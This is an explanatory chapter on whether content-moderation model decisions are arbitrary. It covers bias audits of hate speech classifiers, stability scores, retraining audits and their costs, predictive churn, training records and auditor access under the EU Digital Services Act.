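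Hartmann and colleagues then replaced words for marginalised groups with words for the corresponding majority group and compared the scores. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score at every service. The average increase was 0.24 for "gay" and 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". In a third experiment, they used SHAP to estimate how much each word contributed to the scores of misclassified posts, which took more than a million queries. Words such as "gay" and "jews" contributed strongly to false alarms, and positive words such as "lucky" and "health" to missed hate speech.

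Hartmann and colleagues suspect that annotators had labelled most training posts containing words like "gay" as hateful. This is plausible, since 85% of the sentences with neutral terms for marginalised groups in HateXplain, one of their test datasets, carried a hate label. But queries could not confirm this hypothesis about training. The researchers acknowledge that without access to the weights or detailed documentation, they could not thoroughly analyse why particular failures occurred.

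The measured bias may also come partly from the particular training run each provider deployed. In tests by Baldini and colleagues, changing only the seed could shift such gaps considerably. Zhang and Chu likewise cite work by Cooper and colleagues in which apparent conclusions about fairness proved misleading once arbitrary individual decisions were taken into account. Even when a black-box audit establishes that a service is biased now, it can't show that the bias would survive retraining.

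Repeating the audit doesn't reveal the arbitrariness either. Hartmann and colleagues ran their first two experiments in March and April 2024 and again in June and July, with consistent results. If the providers had not changed their models in between, both rounds tested the same models. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI did not publish adequate information about updates, so an outsider could not tell whether the second round tested a new model.

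### The same sentence about different groups

A more tightly controlled audit comes from Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. They took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a set of tests for hate speech classifiers, and filled each one with terms for seven groups, so that only the group changed. The templates included 325 hateful ones. Four language models judged every sentence at a temperature of 0 and gave a reason for each verdict. For each group, Wang and Song calculated the excess miss rate:

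Excess = average over hateful templates of (miss for this group − average miss for the other six groups)

All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracies on hateful and harmless sentences) above 0.95. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Changing only the group changed Hy4's verdict on 10.5% of the hateful templates.

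The models' stated reasons changed too. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. This kind of contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women.

Queries can clearly reveal that a model treats identical statements differently, which is arbitrary in the everyday sense but need not depend on the training run. Wang and Song note that researchers found the same weakness in fine-tuned classifiers in 2021, which suggests a more lasting cause, perhaps in how people write about and label abuse of women. That inference rests on several separately trained models, and it is tentative because another of the four, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, missed only two of the hateful statements about women.

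Wang and Song could change their prompt because they wrote it, but an outsider querying a platform's moderation system cannot change the platform's. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, reduced the gap for women to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, though both changes were small enough to be due to chance. The definition doesn't mention immigrants, and Hy4's excess miss rate for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. If a platform named its base model and published its full prompt, an outsider could run similar comparisons, but only by rebuilding part of the pipeline, not by querying the deployed system.

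Their sentences are short and artificial, and all four models come from Chinese companies, so the size of the gap may differ for real posts and other models.

### Signs of fragility in a single model

A deployed model's outputs can still hint at which decisions are arbitrary. If a service returns scores and the platform removes posts above 0.90, a post that scores 0.91 seems more likely to get a different decision after retraining than one that scores 0.99. Different decisions on similar posts are another hint. If swapping one word for a synonym reverses the decision, slightly different weights might reverse it too.

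High confidence does not guarantee that a verdict is correct or that it would survive retraining. When Wang and Song asked their models to report a confidence between 0 and 1, MiniMax reported at least 0.9 for 84% of its wrong verdicts. Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, fine-tuned a language model several times on simple artificial data, changing only the seed. The models were about equally accurate, but each had irregular patches where its answer flipped, even in regions where a confident and correct answer should have been easy. The locations of these patches changed from run to run.

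Hamman and colleagues therefore designed a score that looks at a model's behaviour around an input. The method adds small random changes to the input's embedding, the list of numbers that represents its text, to create k neighbours, x₁ to xₖ. Let f(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label. The local stability of the prediction is

S(x) = average of f(xᵢ) − average of |f(x) − f(xᵢ)|

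Suppose the model gives the news report a 0.95 probability of breaking the rule. If it gives every neighbour a probability of 0.94, their average distance from 0.95 is 0.01, so the stability is 0.94 − 0.01, or 0.93. If it gives half of them 0.95 and the other half 0.35, their average is 0.65 and their average distance from 0.95 is 0.30, so the stability is only 0.35, even though the model's confidence about the report is still 0.95.

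To test the score, Hamman and colleagues fine-tuned 40 models with different seeds on each of six datasets, such as records of income or bank customers, with each record written out as text. They checked whether the predictions with low stability in one model were also those on which the 40 models disagreed. The table shows the strength of the rank correlation with pairwise disagreement, where 0 means no relation and 1 means one ranking fully determines the other. Each model had learned from 128 examples.

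| Dataset | Model's confidence | Local stability |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Bank | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Car | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Diabetes | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| German Credit | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Heart | 0.46 | 0.90 |

These results are strong for a method that takes so little computing time. On the Adult dataset, training 100 models took 456 minutes, while the stability score needed only one model, trained in under 5 minutes, and about 19 minutes of calculation. On German Credit, though, the score did slightly worse than plain confidence.

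Hamman and colleagues also applied the score to about 100,000 hospital records and reported that 20% of predictions were confident but unstable. This figure needs caution because they did not retrain models on this dataset to check whether those predictions would actually change. The breakdown also seems inconsistent with the score's definition. Each neighbour contributes its own probability minus the absolute difference between that probability and f(x). The result can never exceed f(x), so a prediction's stability cannot be higher than its confidence. Yet they report 22% of predictions as stable but not confident.

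### Why a hint is not a measurement

Hamman and colleagues' result is consistent with the two-provider argument because it depends on assumptions about the fine-tuned models. They assume that the models' mean probability for an input equals that of an ideal target model, f̄, that each model stays close to f̄ in the neighbourhood of the input, and that none of the functions bends too sharply. A and B run the same model, so every post has the same stability score at both, but B could violate these assumptions without any sign of it in f.

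Given the assumptions, they prove that for any margin ε above a certain minimum,

P( f̄(x) ≥ S(x) − ε ) ≥ 1 − exp(−kε²/32)

A high stability score makes it likely that the average model also favours the predicted label, but the guarantee is weak with the 30 neighbours that Hamman and colleagues used. For a post with a stability of 0.8 and a margin of 0.3, the theorem guarantees an average of 0.5 or above with a probability of only 8%. A 95% guarantee would take about 1,065 neighbours. The minimum margin also depends on how much the fine-tuned models vary, and Hamman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot calculate it directly. The case for the score therefore rests on the experiments.

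Many models can also disagree with the majority even when the average probability is high. If the models give a label an average probability of 0.8, nearly 40% of them could still put it below 0.5 and decide the other way. The theorem gives no information about posts with low stability, which may or may not be contested.

The rank correlations show only whether the score puts posts in the right order within one pipeline. Halving every post's pairwise disagreement would change neither the order nor the correlation. An auditor who finds that 500 of 10,000 posts have low stability therefore doesn't know whether retraining would change 400 of those decisions or 4.

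The auditor also cannot tell in advance whether a new moderation pipeline will behave like Adult, where the score worked very well, or like German Credit. Hamman and colleagues could tell only because they had trained the 40 models. They tested tabular data, not social media posts, and excluded large changes in hyperparameters or training data, which a provider also chooses. The method also needs the model's embeddings, so an auditor who can only send text to a commercial service cannot use it.

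A provider or an auditor with more access could use the score to choose posts for human review, or decide which posts to check first when retraining is expensive. To find out how many decisions are arbitrary, someone has to train the other models and compare their labels, as Apicella and colleagues recommend.

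## Audits that compare several trained models

A retraining audit runs a provider's training pipeline several times and compares the resulting models post by post. It measures how often an equally good model would have decided a post differently, which querying the deployed model cannot reveal. A provider can do this before deployment, but an outside auditor needs the provider's data, code and settings. The next section covers who may demand them.

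### The steps of the audit

The auditor starts by collecting everything that shaped the deployed model, including the labelled posts, the pretrained model, the code, the search for training settings and the rule for choosing a removal threshold. Even an honest provider may hand over an outdated script, so the auditor should check that the deployed model could have come from this pipeline. The simplest check is to rerun the pipeline with the recorded seed, although hardware differences can prevent an exact match. The auditor can also train 19 models with new seeds, add the deployed model, and count how often each of the 20 disagrees with the rest. If the deployed model is an ordinary product of the pipeline, it has a 1 in 20 chance of disagreeing most.

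Next, the auditor decides which training choices to vary. A choice qualifies if the provider had no good reason to prefer its value to the alternatives. The seed and a random data split always qualify. The learning rate can vary only among values that did about equally well on the validation posts. The policy and the annotators' labels stay fixed, because changing them would change what the model is supposed to do. To separate the effect of the seed from that of the other choices, the auditor can vary only the seed in one group of runs and every eligible choice in another. If average pairwise disagreement is 5% in the first group and 8% in the second, the other choices add about three percentage points.

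The auditor should set the accuracy tolerance before training any models. Otherwise, a provider that dislikes the result can argue for a stricter tolerance that excludes the models whose decisions differ, and a critic can argue for a looser one. The auditor can also apply the provider's other release criteria, such as a maximum rate of false alarms for posts about each group. Frohnapfel and colleagues note that their measures work equally well with group-level or fairness conditions in place of overall accuracy. The auditor should also set a separate removal threshold for each retrained model, using the provider's usual rule.

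The auditor then runs all the models on a sample of posts. A random sample shows how common arbitrary decisions are overall, but it contains few violations. At the 2.7% rate that annotators found on Bluesky, 10,000 random posts would include about 270 violations. The auditor should therefore add posts that the provider removed and posts whose authors appealed, and report the results for these separately, since they don't represent ordinary traffic. To measure the gap between two groups with, for example, 35% and 30% arbitrariness to within two percentage points, an auditor needs about 4,200 posts per group.

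For each post, the report should give the conflict ratio and the deployed model's position. The table shows three invented results from an audit with 20 retrained models.

| Post | Deployed model | Retrained models that remove it | Conflict ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| News report quoting a racist chant | Removes | 9 of 20 | 0.45 |
| Friendly use of a slur within the targeted group | Removes | 20 of 20 | 0 |
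| Veiled insult about a religion | Keeps | 18 of 20 | 0.10 |

The deployed model removed the news report, but the runs split almost evenly on it. Removing the friendly post may well have been wrong, but the audit shows no sign that the decision depended on the seed. The insult has a low conflict ratio, but the deployed model was in the small minority that left it up. Nearly any other run would have removed it, which the conflict ratio alone does not show.

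The same comparison works for posts about a particular group. A model from an ordinary training run should be in the minority on a share of those posts roughly equal to their average conflict ratio. If that average is 5% for posts about gay people but the deployed model is in the minority on 12% of them, the provider happened to deploy a model that treats those posts unusually, and another run would probably treat them more typically.

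### How many runs an audit needs

The table uses the earlier formula to find the smallest number of models that gives at least a 95% chance of catching a conflict on a post. The third column assumes that one in five runs misses the tolerance, as happened with the Jigsaw models of Gomez and colleagues. The last column multiplies the number of runs by 3 hours and 15 minutes, the average training time for a Jigsaw model on one A100, a data-centre processor.

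| Share of runs that dissent | Models needed | Training runs | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 8 | 26 |
| 20% | 14 | 18 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 241 |
| 1% | 299 | 374 | 1,216 |

The 95% applies to each post separately. If 5% of runs produce a different decision from the rest on each of 1,000 posts, an audit with 59 models will still miss the disagreement on about 50 posts.

An audit in which every model agrees also leaves some doubt. With M models in agreement, the data are compatible at the 95% level with a dissenting share of up to

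q = 1 − 0.05^(1/M)

A post that all 35 ToxiGen models labeled the same way could still get the other label from 8.2% of training runs, or about one in twelve.

Estimating a conflict ratio takes more models than detecting a conflict. When models split about evenly over a post, an auditor needs 35 of them to estimate the share that remove it to within about 17 percentage points, and 96 to estimate it to within 10. An auditor with 14 models can tell the author of the news report that models disagreed about the post, but can't say with much confidence whether 35% or 60% of training runs would have led to its removal.

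### What the runs cost

For a classifier of the Jigsaw model's size, about 124 million weights, the cost is small. If an A100 rents for $2 an hour, 18 runs cost about $117 and 74 runs about $481, assuming the auditor keeps the provider's settings. Repeating the search for settings each time would cost far more, since the ToxiGen search alone took about 80 hours. The auditor could cover the settings more cheaply by reusing the models that the provider trained during its own search, if the provider kept them. Frohnapfel and colleagues similarly suggest that companies store a small number of accurate alternative models.

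The price of training rises roughly in proportion to a model's number of weights. A model with 8 billion weights is about 65 times as large as the Jigsaw classifier. If the training posts, number of passes and hardware efficiency stay the same, one full fine-tuning run takes about 210 A100 hours. Eighteen runs then take about 3,800 hours and 74 take about 15,500, or roughly $7,500 and $31,000 at the same hourly price. A large platform could afford that, but many researchers could not. Developers can save memory and some computing time by training adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and leaving the rest of the model frozen.

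Almost no one can repeat the pretraining of a large model, so an audit of fine-tuning holds the pretrained model fixed and misses any decisions that depend on the pretraining seed. If a platform moderates with a prompt, the equivalent audit swaps in other equally accurate wordings of the policy and needs no training. Testing fourteen wordings on 10,000 posts would take 140,000 queries.

### Varying the training data

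The calculations above treat the models as independent draws from all the models the provider could have deployed. If the auditor varies the training too little, even thousands of runs can miss most of the conflict among those possible models.

Frohnapfel and colleagues showed this using artificial data with known conflict ratios. The data formed four clusters, two of which overlapped exactly but had opposite labels, so half of the test points had a true conflict ratio of 0.5 and the other half 0. The researchers first trained 10,000 decision trees on the same 8,000 points, varying the trees' settings and seeds, and found far too little conflict. They then trained only 200 trees, each on 800 points drawn at random from the 8,000 with replacement, a method called bootstrapping. The conflict ratios from these trees were close to the true ones and visibly too low only at the highest levels.

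Results on the American employment data were similar. Frohnapfel and colleagues trained 253 trees under each of several methods. Training every tree on the same data revealed the least conflict. Bootstrapping revealed even more people with a conflict ratio above 0.4 than drawing a new training set for each tree did. It also revealed more conflict in nearly all their tests with other datasets and kinds of model, including small neural networks.

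An experiment on COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending, measured how much disagreement between models a limited number of training runs misses. A program can list every small decision tree within the tolerance, and it found more than 2 million. These trees gave conflicting predictions for 52% of people, compared with 48% for only 500 trees from ordinary training.

Decision trees train very quickly, so 200 to 500 models is a small set for them, but 200 runs of the Jigsaw classifier would take 650 hours. For moderation, 14 to 59 models may be a reasonable compromise. Audits should also vary the training data as well as the seed. Drawing as many posts as the original training set contains, with replacement, leaves out about 37% of them each time. If the set includes only four news reports that quote slurs, some runs will train on several copies of them and about 2% of runs will train on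 none. A model trained on much less data could simply be worse, and the tolerance has to be strict enough to exclude it. Frohnapfel and colleagues used wide tolerances for their trees, so their counts of conflicts don't predict what a stricter moderation audit would find.

### Small ensembles and human review

An ensemble combines several models, usually by averaging their scores. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) studied whether a small ensemble can pick out the cases that a person should review. For each of six combinations of task and model, they fine-tuned models with different seeds and kept 100 whose error was within three percentage points of the best. They then randomly drew 500 smaller ensembles of each size from the 100 and compared each ensemble's choices with those of the full set.

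None of the six combinations involved content moderation. Four used BERT or RoBERTa to judge whether film reviews are positive (SST-2) or whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC). The other two used a larger language model, T0, with adapters to predict income (Adult) or whether a bank customer will open a deposit account (Bank).

Their consistency score rewards a clear average and penalises models that change their minds when the input changes slightly. Let f_k(x) be the probability that model k gives to the positive label, let f̄(x) be the average over the M models, and let v₁ to v_S be slightly altered versions of the input's embedding. Then

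c(x) = |f̄(x) − 1/2| − average over k and j of |f_k(x) − f_k(v_j)|

A case goes to a human reviewer if its score falls below a chosen threshold. Suppose five models give the news report probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.4 of breaking the rule, and each probability shifts by 0.05 on average when the input changes. The average probability is 0.62, which is 0.12 from 0.5, so the ensemble's score is 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07. The first model alone would have a score of 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35. With a threshold of 0.25, the report would go to a reviewer under the ensemble but not under the first model alone.

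The table shows the results for BERT on MRPC. The second column gives the share of cases in which both the label's correctness and the review decision matched the result with all 100 models. The last two columns come from adding up the outcomes that Banerjee and colleagues list.

| Models in the ensemble | Same outcome as the full set | Cases sent to a person | Errors that escape review |
|---|---|---|---|
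| 1 | 73% | 21% | 6.8% of cases |
| 3 | 83% | 30% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 89% | 31% | 2.9% |
| 30 | 91% | 31% | 2.7% |
| 100 | – | 38% | 1.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first few extra models. Part of the jump between 30 and 100 models is probably due to the threshold, which the researchers set 0.01 lower for the smaller ensembles.

Some of the benefit, though, comes from more human work. The full set sends 38% of cases to reviewers, nearly twice as many as a single model does. Sending the same number of extra cases at random would have caught errors on only about 1.5% of cases, so the ensemble selects cases better than chance. But a single model with a stricter threshold could also have sent 38% to reviewers, and the comparison doesn't show how many errors would then have gone unreviewed. No large platform could have people review 38% of its posts, so a moderation audit would need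 to test whether the advantage holds when reviewers see, say, one post in a thousand.

Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the score of a small ensemble is unlikely to fall far below that of the full set. The proof covers only inputs for which every model's probability lies within some distance ε₂ of the average. One term in the bound on the chance of a shortfall greater than ε₁ is

2 · exp(−M ε₁² / (8 ε₂²))

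If the permitted shortfall is 0.01 and the probabilities stay within 0.1 of the average, this term alone requires about 2,950 models for the guarantee to reach 95%. On a post that divides the models evenly, ε₂ may be much larger than 0.1. The experiments are therefore better evidence for small ensembles than the theorem is.

They varied only the seed, and they cite earlier work suggesting that bootstrapping may add nothing to ensembles of deep neural networks. This seems to contradict the results of Frohnapfel and colleagues, but an ensemble is meant to predict well, while an audit is meant to find conflicts. Nobody appears to have tested whether bootstrapping exposes more conflict in fine-tuned language models.

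### How weak single-model measures are

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that one model is not enough to show which predictions are contested. Their most striking evidence is the poor performance of the local stability score, which had closely matched pairwise disagreement in tests by Hamman and colleagues, who developed it. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Banerjee and colleagues applied the score to the probability of the positive label, whereas Hamman and colleagues applied it to the probability of whichever label the model predicted. Banerjee and colleagues' version gives a low score to a confident, correct negative prediction, as if the model were unsure.

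The same paper includes a fairer figure, for another measure that gives the same ranking as the original local stability score as long as the altered inputs on average keep the predicted label. The table shows the strength of each measure's rank correlation with pairwise disagreement among the 100 models.

| Task and model | Local stability, positive label | Equivalent of local stability, predicted label | New score, one model | New score, ten models |
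|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC, BERT | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| SST-2, BERT | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| MRPC, RoBERTa | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Bank, T0 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Adult, T0 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.87 |

By this measure, a single model gives a useful but imperfect ranking, and using ten models improves it in every case. The distance of a single model's probability from 0.5 does almost as well as local stability, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.79. In the original tests, though, local stability usually beat this simpler measure by a wide margin. An auditor with little money could reasonably use one model's scores to choose which posts to examine first.

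### Cheaper substitutes for retraining

*Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024), by Hsu, Li and colleagues, applies dropout to a trained model instead of retraining it. Each random selection of units produces a different variant, and variants whose performance stays within the tolerance count as competing models. The researchers report better estimates of multiplicity than the methods they compared it with, at 20 to 5,000 times the speed. Even a 20-fold speedup would cut the time for 18 Jigsaw runs from 59 hours to about three.

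All these variants are made from one trained model, and switching off a few of its units won't necessarily produce a model like one trained with a different seed. Dropout would therefore give identical results for providers A and B in the earlier thought experiment, because both deploy the same model f, even though one trained it with a stable pipeline and the other with an unstable one.

Another approach changes the weights deliberately. Hsiang Hsu and Flavio Calmon introduced a measure called Rashomon capacity in 2022, which describes how widely the scores of competing models spread for one input. For two labels it runs from 1, when all the models give the same scores, to 2, when some are certain of one label and others are certain of the opposite. To find such models without retraining, they start from finished weights w and look for a change Δ that pushes the score for a chosen post x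 as far as possible without raising the model's average loss by more than ε:

maximise f(x; w + Δ), subject to loss(w + Δ) ≤ loss(w) + ε

This search can find rare conflicts that a few dozen ordinary runs would miss, but it can also exaggerate the problem. A network with hundreds of millions of weights may be able to reverse its decision on one post while barely changing the others, so the search could find a competing model for a post that practically every real training run would label the same way. Frohnapfel and colleagues make a related point in favour of ordinary retraining, which tends to produce models that a developer might have deployed. Like dropout, the search stays near one model and requires access to its weights.

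Researchers without access to a provider can try to rebuild its pipeline from public data, as Gomez and colleagues did with two classifiers they downloaded. Their results show that this is difficult even when the original data are public. The downloaded ToxiGen model performed only as well as the worst of the team's 40 runs on the test posts. A model from the same pipeline would have had about a 1 in 41 chance of coming last. The downloaded model also fitted its training posts less closely than the average run, so its developers probably used different settings. The downloaded Jigsaw model was trained on about ten times as much data as the team's versions.

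The gap would be much larger for a commercial platform, because its labelled posts and detailed guidelines are private. Outside replication can show how much arbitrariness to expect from a certain type of pipeline. That can help a regulator decide where to look first, but a journalist can't use it to determine whether the platform removed a particular report arbitrarily.

### Resubmitting posts after each update

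Outsiders have one way to compare real models from the same provider. They can submit a fixed set of posts, save the decisions, and resubmit the posts after each update. The share of decisions that change is called predictive churn. If the provider retrains from scratch and changes only the seed, the expected churn equals the pipeline's average pairwise disagreement.

Each such update gives the outsider a model trained with a new random seed. In the thought experiment, provider A would deploy f every time, while B would have a 97% chance of deploying something else at least once in five updates. The earlier run counts apply here too, but the constraint is the time between updates rather than computing power. At one update per quarter, collecting six models takes 15 months, and collecting the 59 needed to detect a dissenting share of one in twenty takes more than 14 years. If the provider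 continues training from the previous weights, successive versions will resemble each other more than independent runs would, so churn will understate the arbitrariness.

Platforms rarely change only the random seed when they update a model. A platform might also add newly labelled posts, switch to a better base model, lower its removal threshold or rewrite a rule. If it exempts journalism from its ban on slurs, it has a good reason to restore the news report.

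The pattern of the flips can suggest their cause. A lower threshold produces new removals and no restorations. A change to one rule should mostly affect posts that the rule covers. If an update removes 40 posts on various topics and restores 38 others, a new seed and new training data are both plausible causes. A post that disappears, returns and disappears again over three updates, with no announced policy change, is stronger evidence of instability.

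Correct labels for the fixed posts help auditors separate improvement from needless change. Suppose accuracy on 10,000 posts rises from 92.0% to 92.5% while 600 decisions flip. The update has then corrected 325 errors and introduced 275 new ones. An update that corrected 50 errors and changed no other decisions would have achieved the same gain. The 275 people whose posts the platform had previously judged correctly are worse off, although some of the new errors may be a side effect of data that the provider had good reason to add.

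With a language model, sampling can also flip a decision, so the outsider should submit each post twice to every version. Suppose the two decisions differ on 3% of posts under the old version and on 5% under the new one, while a decision from the old version differs from one from the new version on 9%. Sampling accounts for the average of the first two figures, or 4 percentage points, and the update accounts for the other 5.

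The outsider must also know when an update happened, and most of the services that Hartmann and colleagues audited published too little about this. Testing the same posts frequently helps, because a sudden shift in many of their scores suggests a new version. This works best with services that accept text directly. On a social network, the outsider would have to publish the posts, and the platform might recognise them as copies of earlier ones.

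Dai and colleagues built a monitor of this kind, AI Watchman, described in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). It tracks how OpenAI's moderation service, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek respond over time to material on more than 400 social issues. It mainly measures what language models refuse to write about, which is a different task from judging users' posts. They found evidence that it can detect changes in company policy, including unannounced ones. A new training run under an unchanged policy could also shift the responses, and an outsider would need the provider's records to tell which had happened.

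## Training records, advance commitments and legal access for auditors

To find out whether a decision was arbitrary, an auditor needs evidence about models that the provider could have deployed but didn't. Even detailed records may not contain this evidence. In the earlier thought experiment, providers A and B both deployed the model f, but B's pipeline would have produced an equally accurate model, g, with half of all seeds.

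| What the auditor has | What it establishes | Does it tell A from B? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | What f does with the posts sent | No |
| Weights | How f works and what it would do with any post | No |
| Code, data, settings and seed, rerun unchanged | That f came from this pipeline | No |
| The same material, run with new seeds | How often other runs decide differently | Yes |
| A log of every run the provider tried | Which other models the provider had | Only if some of B's runs produced g |
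| A plan fixed before training | Whether the provider followed its own rule in choosing f | No |

Disclosing the seed adds little to an audit for arbitrary decisions. Let T(s) be the model that a pipeline produces with seed s, with everything else held fixed. If the provider used seed 42, an auditor who repeats the run gets T(42), which is the deployed model f. A match shows that the records are complete and that the pipeline produced f. To learn about the alternatives, the auditor has to train T(7), T(8) and so on, which doesn't require the recorded seed.

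Auditors also can't tell from code and data why the provider made its choices. In a policy brief on algorithmic audits, Bloch-Wehba, Fernandez and Morar argue that auditors need information about the design and the people involved inside the company, as well as the model architecture, datasets and source code. In a retraining audit, auditors need this information to decide what to vary. A learning rate of 0.00001 looks the same in the code whether an engineer tested ten values or copied it from a tutorial, but the auditor has a clear reason to try other values only if it was copied.

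### Logs of every run

A provider that searches for good settings has already trained some of the alternative models. Gomez and colleagues' search took 60 runs. If a provider saved each run's labels for 10,000 test posts, the record would take up about 75 kilobytes, and an auditor could count the conflicts among the qualifying models in seconds. Saving the weights of 60 models of that size would take about 85 gigabytes, which would still cost little to store. The auditor could then apply the models to posts that arrive later, such as a news report whose removal a journalist has appealed.

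Many logs contain only settings and scores. They show how many models did about equally well, but not where those models disagreed.

Even a full log is not a random sample of possible models, because search programs often select the next settings based on earlier results, and the seed may change along with the settings. If 3 of 12 qualifying runs produced models that keep the news report up, then equally good models that would have kept it existed, but this doesn't mean that a quarter of all seeds would have produced such a model.

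Logs can also be incomplete for innocent reasons, because engineers delete failed trials or test ideas on other machines. An auditor can check the logs against records of computing time. If the processors ran for 100 hours and the logged runs account for 80, the other 20 hours could have held 15 unlogged runs of an hour and twenty minutes each.

### Proof of training and archived versions

Proof of training is evidence that a particular run produced the deployed weights. In a simple version, the provider saves checkpoints throughout the run, along with the order of the training examples. The auditor picks some intervals between checkpoints at random, repeats the training in each, and checks that the result matches the next checkpoint, allowing for small rounding differences.

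Suppose a training run has 100 intervals and 20 of them don't match the records, perhaps because someone restarted the training with a different file after a crash. An auditor who checks five intervals at random has a 68% chance of finding at least one mismatch. Checking ten raises the chance to 90% and takes about a tenth of the computation of a full rerun. Cryptographic methods can let a provider prove that it followed a procedure without revealing the data or weights, but for large models the proof takes far more computation than the training. Both methods verify only the run that took place.

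By the time a dispute reaches an auditor, the platform may have replaced the model that removed the post. A useful archive keeps dated copies of the weights, removal threshold, written policy, prompt and software, so that the auditor can examine the decision using the system that made it.

An archive also lets an auditor measure predictive churn faster, by running all the saved versions on the same day instead of waiting for each update. The archived policies and thresholds help the auditor separate deliberate changes from unexplained ones. A platform that rents its language model can archive its own prompts but not the supplier's weights, so it depends on the supplier to keep old versions available.

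### Plans and seeds fixed in advance

A provider can commit to its choices before it knows their results. It writes a plan that lists the data, code, range of settings, number of runs and rule for selecting the final model. It then publishes a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short string that doesn't reveal the text but will no longer match it if anyone changes the text. After training, an auditor can read the plan, recompute the hash and check that the provider kept to its rule. The provider should also file the plan with a regulator or another third party, since it could otherwise publish hashes of ten plans and later reveal the most convenient one.

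The plan can take the seed from a public random source, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's service, which publishes a new random number every minute. The provider names a future minute in the plan, waits for the number and computes the seed from it. The plan also needs a rule for failed runs, such as drawing a new seed only if validation accuracy is below 90%. Without such a rule, the provider could call any unwelcome result a failure and draw again.

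Suppose a provider wants to keep an advertiser's post up, and 10% of training runs produce a model that does so. If the provider can train 20 models and choose among them, it has an 88% chance of finding at least one that keeps the post. If it must train a single model with a public seed, the chance is 10%. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) recommends advance plans, proof of training and dated model versions as safeguards against providers that pick whichever model suits them.

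A public seed lets an honest provider show that it didn't pick the seed to get a model it preferred, but the model's decisions are just as arbitrary. Provider B has a one-half probability of removing the news report whether an engineer types in 42 or a public source supplies the number. To measure the arbitrariness as well, the provider could commit to 20 public seeds, train a model with each, deploy the first that meets its standards and keep the others for comparison.

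The computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues developed a broader idea called procedural regularity. A decision process is procedurally regular if it applies the same procedure to everyone, if the operator fixed that procedure before seeing the cases, and if any random choices were fair and open to checking. Cryptographic commitments and proofs can let outsiders verify this without seeing the whole procedure. In the journalist's case, procedural regularity would rule out a special model aimed at their report, but Provider B could meet all three conditions while the report's conflict ratio stayed at 0.5.

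### What users and the public learn under the Digital Services Act

Under Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that removes a post must send the user a statement of reasons. The platform must name the rule it applied and, where applicable, explain its use of automated tools. It doesn't have to identify the model version or report whether similar models would have produced a different decision.

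Online platforms also send these statements to a public database, but the statements are often of poor quality. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies which found that platforms often cite a general breach of their terms and rarely fill in the field that links to the relevant rule. Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but recorded no fully automated actions in the database. A version number in each statement would help an auditor match a removal to an archived model, but only if platforms filled in that field more reliably than they fill in the existing ones.

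Article 15 requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate. The largest platforms must break these down by official EU language. A tool's error rate puts only a loose limit on how many of its decisions are arbitrary. Tessa and colleagues add that many platforms don't clearly explain how they compile their statistics.

Users can also complain to the platform, which is not allowed to decide the complaint solely by automated means. They can then go to an outside dispute body, but its decision is not binding. These rights can get the news report restored, but they don't give users access to the training records.

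### Independent audits, researchers and inspections

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, name KPMG, EY and Deloitte among the firms that do these audits. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 20.10.2023* (2023).

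Auditors have much wider access than a black-box audit allows. Providers must give them all data necessary for the audit, including personal data, and access to their IT systems, testing environments, staff and premises. Providers must also hand over present and past measurements from their internal controls. Each audit covers the whole period since the previous one, so its scope includes every model version deployed in between. Some providers had asked for a check at a single point in time instead.

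The regulation's recitals, which guide interpretation but aren't binding, give examples of tests. Auditors may independently reproduce accuracy figures, which requires only the deployed model and some labelled posts. They may also test a system to gather information that the provider has not previously documented. That could include retraining the model, since an honest provider may never have measured how much the models it could have trained disagree with each other.

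The word "necessary" is the difficulty, because auditors check compliance with the DSA's obligations, and none of these expressly requires retrained models to agree. The closest are Article 14, which requires platforms to enforce their terms in a diligent, objective and proportionate way, and Article 34, which requires the largest platforms to assess risks to freedom of expression. An auditor could argue that enforcement isn't objective if it depends on a random seed. The provider could reply that applying one model to everyone is objective. The question appears to be untested in court.

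The auditor also starts from the provider's own benchmarks. If these cover only accuracy, a model can pass no matter how unstable its pipeline is. The auditor can still criticize the benchmarks through the verdict "positive with comments", even when the provider has met them. Arbitrariness might well first appear in an audit report as such a comment.

It is unclear whether any DSA audit has tested retraining. Platforms may remove confidential information from the published reports, so the public versions might not show such a test. Sekwenz and colleagues propose drawing samples of posts and judging them against the law and the platform's terms. This is a sound way to find wrong decisions, but it would not distinguish provider A from provider B.

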